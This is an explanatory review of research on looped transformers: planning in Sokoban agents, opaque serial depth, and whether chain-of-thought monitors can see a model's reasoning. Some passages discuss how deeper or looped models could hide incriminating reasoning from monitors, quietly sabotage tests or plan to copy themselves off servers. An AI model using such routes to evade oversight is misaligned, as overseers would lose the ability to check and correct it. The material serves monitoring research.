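A looped network's state can settle even without training. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran 12-layer looped transformers with random weights. The state settled under most of the rescaling schemes they tried when the input entered at every loop, but it was unstable under all of them when the input entered only once. A network with random weights hasn't learned any options to search or a criterion for choosing among them, so its convergence must come from the architecture.

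A network can also solve a problem without settling, as Knutson and colleagues found with mazes.

### A network that learned to play Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 10 × 10 levels with four boxes. The networks saw a picture of the level and learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing the level. They had no game simulator and no tree search.

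The main design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a hidden state laid out like the puzzle, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. A layer updates each square from its neighbours and from its own memory. The best-studied version runs a stack of three layers three times before every move, for an effective depth of nine layers. It also keeps its hidden state from one move to the next, so over a 30-move game it applies the stack 90 times to the same continuing state.

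After a billion moves of training, the DRC solved 99 per cent of new levels, compared with 96 per cent for a ResNet, a deep image network with no recurrence, and 84 per cent for a design with built-in simulations of future moves. The DRC also learned faster, solving 80 per cent after 20 million moves, when the ResNet solved 14 per cent.

Guez and colleagues also made the trained networks stand still for up to ten moves at the start of each level, which gave them more loops on an unchanged puzzle. The networks' success on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5 per cent. That answers the fourth question, but a network refining a single guess could also benefit from extra time.

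### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC and looked for plans inside it. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the network would next push a box off that square, or "never". Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. The probes predicted these events far better from the hidden state than from the board, even though the simplest probes used only one square's numbers and had only 160 parameters.

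When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, they usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one. Holding the player still for five moves gave the network 15 extra passes, and over those passes the decoded plan matched the later play more closely.

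They then edited the plan, testing changes to the player's route on 200 levels and to a box's route on another 200. Each level had a short route and a long one, and the unedited network took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the hidden state at squares on the short route, and the vector for the direction they wanted at squares on the long route. An edit succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table shows success rates in per cent, next to those for random vectors of similar size.

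| Layer edited | Player's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results for random vectors varied widely, but the trained vectors clearly did better, so the represented plan controls the moves. The experiment leaves the third question open because Bush and colleagues changed the plan itself, not a score attached to it.

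Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) made similar edits on standard hard levels. Their probe for box directions predicted more than 90 per cent of pushes 50 moves ahead. Edits with this probe redirected a box as intended 49 per cent of the time, or 82 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them. Part of the difference arose because the network rarely followed an edit that would obviously trap a box.

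The network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every move lowers its score. Most of the 13,702 circles collected began in the first five moves of a level. On a 100-point scale, the accuracy of the decoded plan improved by 0.96 points per move during circles and by 0.60 at comparable moments outside them. Making the player stand still for six moves at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The network had no halting rule to give it more loops on a hard level, but it had learned to get them by walking in circles.

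Taufeeque and colleagues did not find search in the network they studied in 2024. They found no probe that could read the value of competing plans, and the number of idle moves a level needed was unrelated to how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, did on it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network refines a plan without comparing several.

### How it chooses between two routes

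Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, came closer to an answer by examining the weights directly. The network's three layers hold 96 numbers for each square, one per channel. In 59 of these channels, which the paper calls path channels, the numbers represent future movement. For example, a high value in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing the values that the path channels carried over from earlier moves cut the share of levels solved by about 58 per cent. Erasing those in the other 37 channels cut it by about 10 per cent, and erasing those in a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41 per cent.

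The network builds a route in roughly four steps:

1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. On every pass, the same weights extend the marks along their direction, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker weights allow a route to turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values. The weights that extend a route also carry these values back along it, which erases the blocked part.
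4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

In one level, a box could reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. The hidden state represented both routes from the first pass. "Down" was slightly stronger and suppressed "right" within the next two moves. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. The network therefore does hold rival options at the same time, which answers the first question.

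Whether the network optimizes is harder to answer. The strength of a mark is the closest thing to a score, because obstacles lower it and the network takes the more strongly marked route. Yet the strength doesn't reflect a route's length, although training deducted 0.1 points for every move. The network tends to take short routes because their two ends meet sooner. If each end grows by one square per pass, an eight-square route is complete after four passes and a twelve-square route after six. Taufeeque and colleagues used this timing to make the network take the longer of two routes. Other edits to the path channels for boxes and player changed the network's next move 88 per cent of the time.

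Taufeeque and colleagues call the network an agentic mesa-optimizer, which is reasonable if competition between partly built routes counts as scoring. Their own 2024 definition of search requires evaluating each plan's predicted outcome, and the network does this only partly. It checks whether a route is blocked, but they found no mechanism that adds up the reward for the whole route. The network's preferences differ from its training reward, a harmless version of the mismatch that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

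The mechanism also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting weights. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 levels.

### Planning without loops

Looping is not necessary for this kind of planning. Guez and colleagues compared the three-layer stack, run three times per move, with nine different layers run once. The nine-layer version learned more slowly at first but eventually solved more of the medium-difficulty levels, 94 per cent compared with 91.5. A single layer repeated nine times did worse than both on the standard levels.

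The nine-layer network still carried its hidden state from move to move, so it reused its weights throughout a game. A ResNet carries no hidden state between moves, but Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in one that plays Sokoban. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also found that a ResNet contained a plan that influenced its moves.

Jenner and colleagues (2024) found evidence of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose transformer has no loops. Bush and colleagues point out that the study did not investigate a wider capacity to plan. A network can look ahead by representing its best future move without also representing the alternative moves and a score for each. The result therefore shows that a network can calculate about the future without loops, but leaves open whether Leela's network is searching.

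### What successive loops do in language models

In a language model, a later loop could carry out the next step of a problem, as in the small networks of Sesodia and colleagues that followed one pointer per loop. It could instead repeat the same stages on a better hidden state, or refine a guess that the first loop had already made.

Blayney and colleagues found clear repetition of processing stages in looped models. Ordinary language models tend to move information between tokens in their early layers, build general representations in the middle, and sharpen the next-token prediction near the end. To track the first stage, they measured how widely each token spreads its attention, from 0 if it attends to only one token to 1 if it attends evenly to all the tokens available to it.

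In Ouro and Parcae, each loop went through a full set of stages similar to those of a comparable ordinary model, and the next loop repeated them. At the start of each later loop, Ouro's early layers moved the state away from the nearly finished prediction, and its later layers then sharpened the prediction again. A Llama model converted to looping repeated only the middle stages, because separate layers handled the beginning and end.

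Huginn did not match the stages of any ordinary model that Blayney and colleagues compared it with. They trained probes to answer school science questions from its hidden state, and the probes improved for about ten loops before levelling off. This looks like gradual refinement, but the probes could improve because the network represents the question better, without it comparing possible answers.

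A network that repeats the same stages could still be searching. The Sokoban network also applies the same weights on every pass, and any looped optimizer would repeat its update. How often later loops change the model's choice is more informative.

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) measured how many loops eight models ran before their most likely choice for each token of an answer stopped changing. In the four Ouro models, Parcae and a looped version of OLMo 2, 76 to 89 per cent of tokens were final after one loop. Between 73 and 88 per cent of the total change in the predicted probabilities came after the top token was final, as the gap between the top two candidates kept growing. In a converted Qwen model, 96 per cent of tokens were final by the second loop. Huginn was much slower, with 33 per cent final after one loop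 and 90 per cent only after 8 to 11.

This evidence suggests that most looping in most of the models makes small refinements to a prediction. Harder problems made little difference, as the top token changed about as often on the easiest level of a mathematics test as on the hardest, with a gap of less than 0.08 changes per token. Huginn on arithmetic was the exception, with 1.3 changes per token for one-digit numbers and 1.7 for three-digit ones.

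These averages may hide the tokens that matter most. Much of a written solution is predictable, such as the end of a phrase or a number copied from the line above, and most of the reasoning may happen in the 11 to 24 per cent of tokens that were not final after one loop. One loop also means very different amounts of computation, from four layers in Huginn to 48 in the larger Ouro. Block size can't fully explain why models choose most tokens early, because the OLMo 2 model did so with a six-layer block.

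One measurement by Olszowiec and colleagues suggests that a later loop can do something new. They gave the models prompts that stated the answer to a question, then measured how much attention the last token gave to the words of the answer. In the first loop, no model gave those words more attention than an even spread would. The smaller Ouro model then raised its attention 16-fold within two loops, to about twice the even share, and Huginn reached a similar level more gradually. Parcae and the OLMo 2 model never rose above the even share.

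Later loops can also replace correct predictions with wrong ones. Olszowiec and colleagues tested how well each loop of the smaller Ouro-Thinking model predicted the next word of a prompt. Later loops corrected 7.0 per cent of first guesses and changed 9.1 per cent from right to wrong. Across the eight models, an earlier loop was right and the last loop wrong for 3 to 11 per cent of prompt tokens.

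### Changing an answer between loops

Cui and Ye (2026) argue in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* that Huginn does search. They gave it 260 four-choice questions and recorded the probability of each answer after each of 30 loops. The probabilities started roughly equal, then one answer became the most likely, and the model either kept it or switched to another.

They counted a switch as backtracking if one answer led for at least three loops and then a different answer, which became the final one, led for at least three. This happened on 32 per cent of questions. In 72 per cent of these cases, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. For example, on a question about how starfish are classified, Huginn's leading answer changed from "fish" to "echinoderm", which is correct.

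Two variations tested whether the loops respond to difficulty. Huginn's probabilities took 54 per cent more loops to stop changing when the wrong answers were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When Cui and Ye removed the correct answer, the probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 loops.

These results show that Huginn can change its answer, often for the better, but not that it scores the alternatives to choose between them. Its effective depth is only 16 layers after three loops and 52 after twelve, so reading out the answer after each loop is much like reading the output of a shallow network and then a deeper one. A shallow network may pick "fish" because the word appears inside "starfish", while a deeper one may avoid the mistake because it draws on more knowledge. The change in answer would look like backtracking even if the model only refined a single estimate.

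Cui and Ye found that accuracy was 34 per cent higher on questions with backtracking, but this comparison has a similar weakness, since those questions may differ from the rest in other ways. The model also ended on the right answer in only 52 per cent of the switches. Answering the third question of the test would require changing a score inside the loop and checking whether the answer changed as predicted. Cui and Ye changed the questions but not the hidden states.

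### Why games give clearer answers

The results for Sokoban and language differ partly because researchers knew what to look for in Sokoban. A box can move in only four directions, the goal is fixed, and every square has its own place in the hidden state. In a language model, the options might be words, arguments or ways of solving a problem. Nobody can list them in advance, and the criterion for choosing among them could change from one sentence to the next. A model could therefore be comparing options that no existing probe would detect, so these studies are only weak evidence that looped language models don't search.

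Training may also explain part of the difference. In Sokoban, a bad push can lose the level many moves later, so reinforcement learning rewards a network for looking ahead. A language model trained to predict text can often predict the next token well without a plan. Many developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models on long problems with checkable answers, which is closer to the Sokoban training. Bush and colleagues compare their network's revised plans to the self-correction that DeepSeek R1 learned this way, but R1 corrects itself in written text and has no loops that would let it do so without writing.

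## How much reasoning can a looped model do without writing it down?

The amount of serial work a looped model can do per token without writing it down grows in proportion to its loop count. If one token's early loops can read what the previous token's late loops stored, the loop count no longer sets a limit. Depth determines only the most a model can do, so researchers test how much of it models use by asking them hard questions and allowing no written working.

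### Why long reasoning normally shows up in the text

Developers can monitor a reasoning model by having another system read its chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this works partly because of how transformers are built. Information can move up from one layer to the next, or across from an earlier token to a later one through attention, but it cannot move down to a lower layer. Layer 5 at one token can read the states that entered layer 5 at earlier tokens, but not the states that left layer 30. A chain of dependent steps in a 40-layer model can therefore pass through at most 40 layers, however many tokens it crosses. To continue the chain, the model has to write a token and start again at the bottom layer from what it wrote.

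This shows that part of any long calculation must be in the text, but not that people can understand it. For that, Korbak and colleagues rely on a second premise, that models learn from human writing and so by default use words roughly as people do. They acknowledge that a model could write the innocent part of its reasoning and keep the incriminating part in its layers, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. Models also write out reasoning they could have done silently, and a monitor that depends on this habit fails if models stop doing so. Korbak and colleagues name Huginn among the designs that could weaken the argument.

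### Measuring the longest hidden chain

Counting layers is the obvious way to measure this, but "layer" has no fixed meaning. An attention step does more serial work than a single multiplication, and it is unclear whether rescaling should count separately. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, of Google DeepMind, avoid the problem in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* by breaking the network into a circuit of elementary gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of a network f is then

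Depth(f) = the smallest, over all circuits C that compute f, of the longest path through C

where the size of C may grow only as a polynomial in the number of parameters. Without that condition, a gigantic lookup table could make any long computation look shallow.

The next step is to mark the points in the computation that people can read, normally the prompt and each written token. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any calculation that runs from readable points to another readable point without passing through one in between.

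A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of 9 if each hidden unit replaces negative numbers with zero. The first hidden layer has a depth of 2, one step to multiply and one to replace negatives with zero. Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by their weights at the same time, adds the products in pairs over two rounds and replaces a negative result with zero, for a depth of 4. The output needs one multiplication and two rounds of adding, for a depth of 3. Most of the depth in a large model comes from sums like these, and adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds.

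Finding the shallowest possible circuit for a real model is probably intractable, but any correct circuit gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Upper bound on depth | At the longest text allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
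| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model. They also worked out how depth grows in other designs, with L layers, vectors of length D and K unwritten "thoughts":

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers that pass a state from token to token | (L + T) log D |
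| Transformer that feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input | K · L (log T + log D) |

The recurrent row describes a network that carries a state along the text instead of looping over depth. With 40 layers and a text of 10,000 tokens, it has an unreadable path of about 10,040 steps, compared with 40 for a 40-layer transformer. In the last row, a thousand unwritten thoughts make the model a thousand times as deep.

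Depth also affects whether a network can plan internally. If widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, some general planning problems can't be solved by shallow circuits of reasonable size, so a network would struggle to solve large ones in a single forward pass. But the conjectures are about problems that grow without limit, so they don't determine how large a plan a network can compute in 4,000 or 11,000 steps.

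### Entry, loops and exit

For a looped model, opaque serial depth adds up as effective depth does, with the shared block (the core) counted once per loop:

depth = entry + loops × core + exit

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rule of thumb for how much an ordinary transformer layer contributes:

4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17

The brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B, the rule gives 1,976 steps over 26 layers, close to the 1,954 from a careful count. Both figures use a more generous way of counting than Google DeepMind's, so they are lower than the 4,490 above. Huginn's vectors have 5,280 numbers and its training texts had 4,096 tokens, so each of its layers contributes about 52 + 12 + 17 = 81 steps.

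| Loops | Layers applied | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 = 20 | 1,600 |
| 32 | 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 | 10,700 |

The estimate leaves out the small matrix that combines the state with the input at the start of each loop. Huginn is shallower than Gemma 3 1B with four loops and more than five times as deep with 32. Running eight times as many loops gives somewhat less than eight times the depth because the entry and exit layers run only once.

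Running the whole stack of a 120-layer model twice doubles its depth, which is a big jump by past standards. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, this implies about 22 per cent more depth each year, or a doubling every three to four years. A second loop could double depth in a single model generation.

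### Which points count as readable

These calculations depend on which points count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a strict test that a company can apply before it trains a model. A point counts only if it outputs text or similar material, such as code, that the model first learned to produce by imitating human examples. The model must not gain new symbols without human meanings or be altered to treat its tokens as some other kind of data, and training must not send gradients back through the tokens. Sheffield and colleagues call the longest path between such points NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node-separated" depth.

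The state that a looped model passes from loop to loop fails the test, so all of its loops count towards its NLS depth. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't affect this measure, even if it makes the chain of thought unreadable, so a model with low NLS depth can still write gibberish. The measure has this limitation because it is available in advance.

Different counting rules also give very different numbers. When Sheffield and colleagues let each gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, several operations can merge into one, and the depth of Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 steps to 1,954. A depth of 10,000 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the counting rule, and they recommend reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, computed by the same method.

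Even a correct step count can overstate how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, does two long normalizations in each of its 61 layers, and each normalization adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200. Each one works on 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't hide any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues treat this as a flaw in their definition and suggest that a better measure might weight each path by how much computation it does.

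The hardest cases are models whose intermediate states people can partly read. Google's DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text and revises it in up to 48 passes, much as a looped network revises its hidden state. Each pass gives the next a draft in tokens and a vector for each position. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if the vectors count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable. When they reduced each vector to the model's eight most likely tokens for that position, its scores on mathematics, coding and science tests held up. This is good evidence for the lower figure, but the model still counts as deep under Sheffield and colleagues' rules.

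The result may not apply to looped models, because DiffusionGemma builds each vector by averaging the vectors of likely tokens, which pushes it towards something a person can translate. Huginn passes on its hidden state without this averaging.

### When one token's loops feed the next

The number of loops per token caps a looped model's depth only when each loop reads just what the same loop stored for earlier tokens. A standard looped model works this way and needs a separate cache for every loop. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could work with less memory. They gave each token a fixed number of memory slots, k, and had loop i read and write slot i mod k (the remainder when i is divided by k), so later loops overwrite what earlier ones stored. With four slots, Huginn scored 5.86 on a chat benchmark, compared with 5.63 for the standard version.

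The saving lets a token's early loops read the work of an earlier token's late loops. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token and has five slots. Loops 1 and 6 share a slot, as do 2 and 7, and so on. When the first token is finished, loop 6 has overwritten what loop 1 stored. The second token's loop 1 therefore reads loop 6's work, which already builds on five earlier loops. The second token runs five more loops and stores its own loop 6 for the third token to read.

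| Token | What its loop 1 reads | Loops behind what its loop 6 stores |
|---|---|---|
| First | nothing earlier | 5 |
| Second | the first token's loop 6 | 10 |
| Third | the second token's loop 6 | 15 |
| Hundredth | the 99th token's loop 6 | 500 |

Each earlier token adds five loops to the chain and the last token can run all ten, so the longest chain after n tokens is 5(n − 1) + 10 loops. That is 505 loops after 100 tokens and 5,005 after 1,000, though no token gets more than ten. The model still has to write the tokens, but they could be filler, because the chain doesn't pass through them. Sheffield and colleagues likewise conclude that a shared cache makes depth grow linearly with the number of tokens.

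Geiping and colleagues tried another shortcut that has the same effect. They started each token from the previous token's final state instead of from random numbers, which saved one or two loops per token. With ten loops per token, the chain grows by ten loops for every token written.

A model may make little use of these paths, even though its architecture allows them. Huginn was not trained with either shortcut. Its random starting states also push it towards path independence, which would erase most of the information in an inherited state. The cache is the more plausible channel, because keys and values feed directly into attention at every loop. Training a model with a shared cache would encourage it to use that path.

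The path also works only when the model processes tokens one after another, as it does when generating text. Models usually process a prompt in parallel, running loop 1 for every token before running loop 6 for any token. The results of later loops don't exist yet when loop 1 runs, so the hidden chain can't grow during this step.

### What models solve with no written working

A model's no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) capability is what it can solve without writing out its reasoning. In the 2026 paper *Think Fast*, Gould, Ward and colleagues measured it as a time horizon, the length of task, in minutes of human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. Across 35 open-weight models, a doubling of the horizon was associated with 1.3 times as many layers, or with 4.2 times as many parameters.

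These two figures give very different forecasts for looping. If a second loop counts as doubling the layers, the horizon should grow about sixfold. If it counts as extra parameters, two loops are equivalent to about 1.4 blocks under the exponent that Schwethelm and colleagues measured, and the horizon should grow by less than a fifth. The two fits probably describe one trend, since larger models also tend to be deeper, and neither can separate the effect of depth from the effects of size or better training.

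In tests of unwritten reasoning, a model may not use its full ability when told to answer at once, while heavy fine-tuning might teach it skills it didn't have, as Sheffield and colleagues point out. Results also depend on how much the model can compute in parallel. When researchers added 500 counting numbers to the end of competition mathematics questions, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points from 77 per cent, although extra prompt tokens add almost no serial depth in an ordinary transformer.

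GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's reportedly looped model, also scores too high on the *Think Fast* tests for them to locate its limit. It got at least 98 per cent on ten of the 37. A direct fit put its horizon at 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary tests of longer tasks, all scored zero, lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, and dropping the saturated tests lowered it to 9. The researchers settled on a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Their estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes, though its range also reached an hour. One reader objected to the imaginary zeros, because Astra might well solve some tasks that take people several hours. Astra's horizon does seem longer than GPT-5.5's, but how much longer is very uncertain.

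A forum benchmark of long mental arithmetic tests serial steps more directly. Its prompts give starting values for up to four variables, then list line after line of updates, such as replacing b with b − d, and ask for one variable's final value. The benchmark's creator confirmed that the models produced no hidden reasoning tokens. Astra could handle about four times as many lines as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as many as GPT-4, although OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

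The author then found that Astra could sometimes predict the result without doing every step. Whole-number division maps many inputs to the same small answer, so early steps often stop affecting the result. Two new versions removed division and multiplication. One used only swaps, and the other used addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. Every model did worse on them, and Astra's lead shrank to about threefold. The author cautioned that the first result proved nothing by itself, and couldn't get results for Claude models because their provider blocked the requests.

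The swap version is a weaker test of serial depth than it seems, because a network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, as untied transformers do with shuffles. The bitwise version is harder to shorten. The author built the benchmark with the shared-cache path in mind, but the prompt contains all the steps and the answer is a single number, so a shared cache can't explain Astra's lead if Astra reads prompts in parallel.

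Another informal test required models to chain facts. Each question gave a clue to a capital city. The model had to work out the city, identify the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The clue varied, and each model answered every version 20 to 50 times.

| Clue to the capital city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
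|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but the river is the longest through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but Ulm is described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training. One possible explanation is that looping lets the model use the same stored facts again. In an untied network, a step that first needs a fact at layer 30 can't retrieve it if it is stored only in layer 10. A looped network runs layer 10 again on its next pass. If this is right, two loops could help with chains of facts more than the same total number of separate layers, and depth alone would understate the change. Astra is also a stronger model in general, so these comparisons can't show that looping is the cause.

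### How much extra depth would be too much?

One forum user estimated that a model about eight times as deep as today's could do silently what today's models do in writing, so monitoring its text would lose most of its value. The user judged from the *Think Fast* results that recent models' horizons are seven or eight doublings longer with a chain of thought than without one. If each doubling takes 1.3 times the layers, eight doublings take 1.3⁸, or about 8.2, times the layers.

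The author later switched from layers to parameters, which raised the threshold to 4.2⁸, or roughly 100,000 times. If doubling the loops is worth about 1.4 times the parameters, reaching that threshold would take more than 30 doublings, or billions of loops. Both calculations use the same data and the same eight doublings of the horizon. But parameter counts vary far more between models than layer counts do, so each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a much larger factor in parameters, and raising that factor to the eighth power greatly widens a modest gap.

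Neither estimate is reliable. In the layer-based estimate, some of the gains attributed to depth probably came from size and training. The parameter-based estimate doesn't account for serial work, where looping helps most, as the pointer and variable-tracking experiments showed. Both also extrapolate a trend among existing models far beyond the tested range, and looped language models usually stop improving near the loop count they trained with.

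A commenter suggested counting hidden tokens instead, so that eight doublings of serial capacity would replace about 2⁸ = 256 tokens of writing. Another replied that a model allowed to write two tokens doesn't solve problems twice as long as a model allowed one. Still, a token count can be compared with what a particular task requires. Many plans for quietly sabotaging a test might fit into 256 tokens, but a plan to copy a model out of a company's servers unnoticed probably wouldn't.

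Sheffield and colleagues worry at a much lower level, since they regard even a doubling from looping as equal to years of ordinary growth. They are comparing it with the past pace of change, which doesn't identify a depth at which monitoring fails. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) sets no numerical limit either. Under the proposal, companies would publish the range of opaque serial depth across all their general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outsiders would verify the range. Companies could also, or instead, track no-CoT scores against overall capability. This would reveal an architecture that raised no-CoT scores much faster than overall capability, even without a known limit on how many loops are safe.

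## Can people read what happens between loops?

People can often read the word a looped model would produce if it stopped after a given loop, but they can rarely tell how the model arrived at it. Researchers have decoded the states between loops in both Huginn and Ouro. The decoded words show guesses forming, settling and sometimes changing, with little sign of the reasoning behind a change.

### Stopping the model early

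The usual tool is the logit lens, which decodes a hidden state from partway through a model as if it were the final one. A language model ends by rescaling its last hidden state and comparing it with a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same steps to an earlier state s:

probabilities = softmax(Norm(s) · W)

Norm is the rescaling and W holds the token vectors. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, "fish" with the vector (1, 0) and "echinoderm" with (0, 1), and ignore the rescaling. A state of (2, 1) after loop 3 gives scores of 2 and 1, which softmax turns into a 73 per cent probability for "fish". If the state has moved to (1, 3) by loop 12, the lens gives 88 per cent for "echinoderm".

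In an ordinary model the lens often fails in the middle layers, because training applies the output step only to the last layer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* tested Qwen3.6-27B, an untied model with 64 layers. Between layers 8 and 40, the top decoded word matched the model's output word at no more than 9 per cent of positions.

Training with varying loop counts changes this. Huginn might run nine loops on one batch of text and 40 on the next, so its exit layers have to turn the state after almost any loop into a good prediction. For this reason Cui and Ye call their readout exact, meaning that the decoded probabilities are the ones Huginn would have output if it had stopped there. Ouro's later training stages used a fixed number of loops, but its developers scored its prediction after every loop, which has a similar effect. Decoding also takes little compute. An earlier Ouro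 state needs only the final rescaling and the vocabulary step, while a Huginn state must first pass through the exit layers, as *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) describes.

Training makes the states readable only at the points where the model could have stopped. In Ouro, the top word decoded from the state matched the model's next word at 64 to 71 per cent of positions at the ends of loops, but at 1 to 7 per cent in the middle of a loop. The larger Ouro has 48 layers in its block, compared with four in Huginn, so most of its computation lies between readable points.

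### Looking for hidden working in Huginn

If Huginn reasons step by step in its hidden state, its intermediate results might show up in the decoded words. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for them in sums such as (9 + 8) × 2, telling the model to give the answer straight away. They ran 16 loops and decoded the state after every layer, once with the plain logit lens and once through the exit layers. The two methods gave very different words for the same state:

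| State decoded | Logit lens | Through the exit layers |
|---|---|---|
| After the block's first layer | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| After the block's fourth layer | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The fourth layer's output normally goes to the exit layers, so it makes sense that only they can decode it. But someone who used the plain lens on it would have wrongly concluded that it was gibberish.

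For the main test, Lu and colleagues kept 67 questions that Huginn got right and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If Huginn worked in steps, 6 should move towards the top of its list of likely words first, and 7 some loops later. Instead, both rose quickly in the early loops, with the final answer generally ahead. In most examples the two swapped places around the sixth loop, and Lu and colleagues could not explain why.

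This is weak evidence against hidden reasoning. Huginn answered only 19 per cent of these sums correctly, so it may have had no reliable method for the lens to find. The lens also detects words the model is about to write, and the model was instructed not to write intermediate results. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed subtler or more distributed working, but their accuracy figures suggest there was little of it. On GSM8K without written working, Huginn scored 3.1 per cent with four loops, 4.9 with 32 and 4.6 with 256. With written working and 64 loops, it scored 25 to 38 per cent, depending on how strictly the answers were marked.

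Decoding can still show when an answer changes. In BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour project, Huginn had to add 732 and 359 (1091). The decoded third digit was "0" up to loop 22 and "9" from loop 23, so a run of 16 loops would have given the wrong digit. On a word problem about a bakery, one decoded word was "adding". Huginn's answer also changed between loops when it switched from "fish" to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye averaged over 25 orderings of the options, so a preference for the first or last option can't explain that switch. However, their readout tracked only the probabilities of four given answers, which don't explain why Huginn moved away from "fish".

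### A lens that finds intermediate ideas

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* found intermediate steps with a different tool, the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates how changes to a state affect later states, uses that estimate to carry the state forward to a point where it can be read, and then decodes it.

For the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the lens picked up "boots", "footwear" and "shoe" in Ouro's first loop. From the second loop on, it picked up "Italy", a word that was not in the prompt. For "the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands", "Paris" was already the top word at the end of the first loop. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appeared in the state from the second loop, but the full answer settled only in the fourth.

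Asked directly which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, Ouro correctly named the Italian lira. Across its loops, traces of "Italy" in the hidden state rose from 177 to 390, while traces of the wrong answer "euro" peaked at 259 in the second loop and fell to 188. Huginn answered "euro", and "Italy" hardly appeared in its hidden state. This is the closest anyone has come to reading a step of reasoning between a language model's loops, but the evidence comes from a handful of short prompts, each with one obvious unstated step.

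The same study also tested whether Huginn builds up a long calculation in its state. Huginn receives the encoded prompt again at every loop, so the researchers replaced it partway through a run of 16 loops with the encoding of a prompt that differed by one word. In all 30 trials, the final answer switched to the one for the new prompt, even when the swap came at loop 12, and the old answer faded within about two loops. So on these short factual prompts, Huginn keeps recomputing its answer from the input and carries little forward. It might rely more on its state for problems with many dependent steps.

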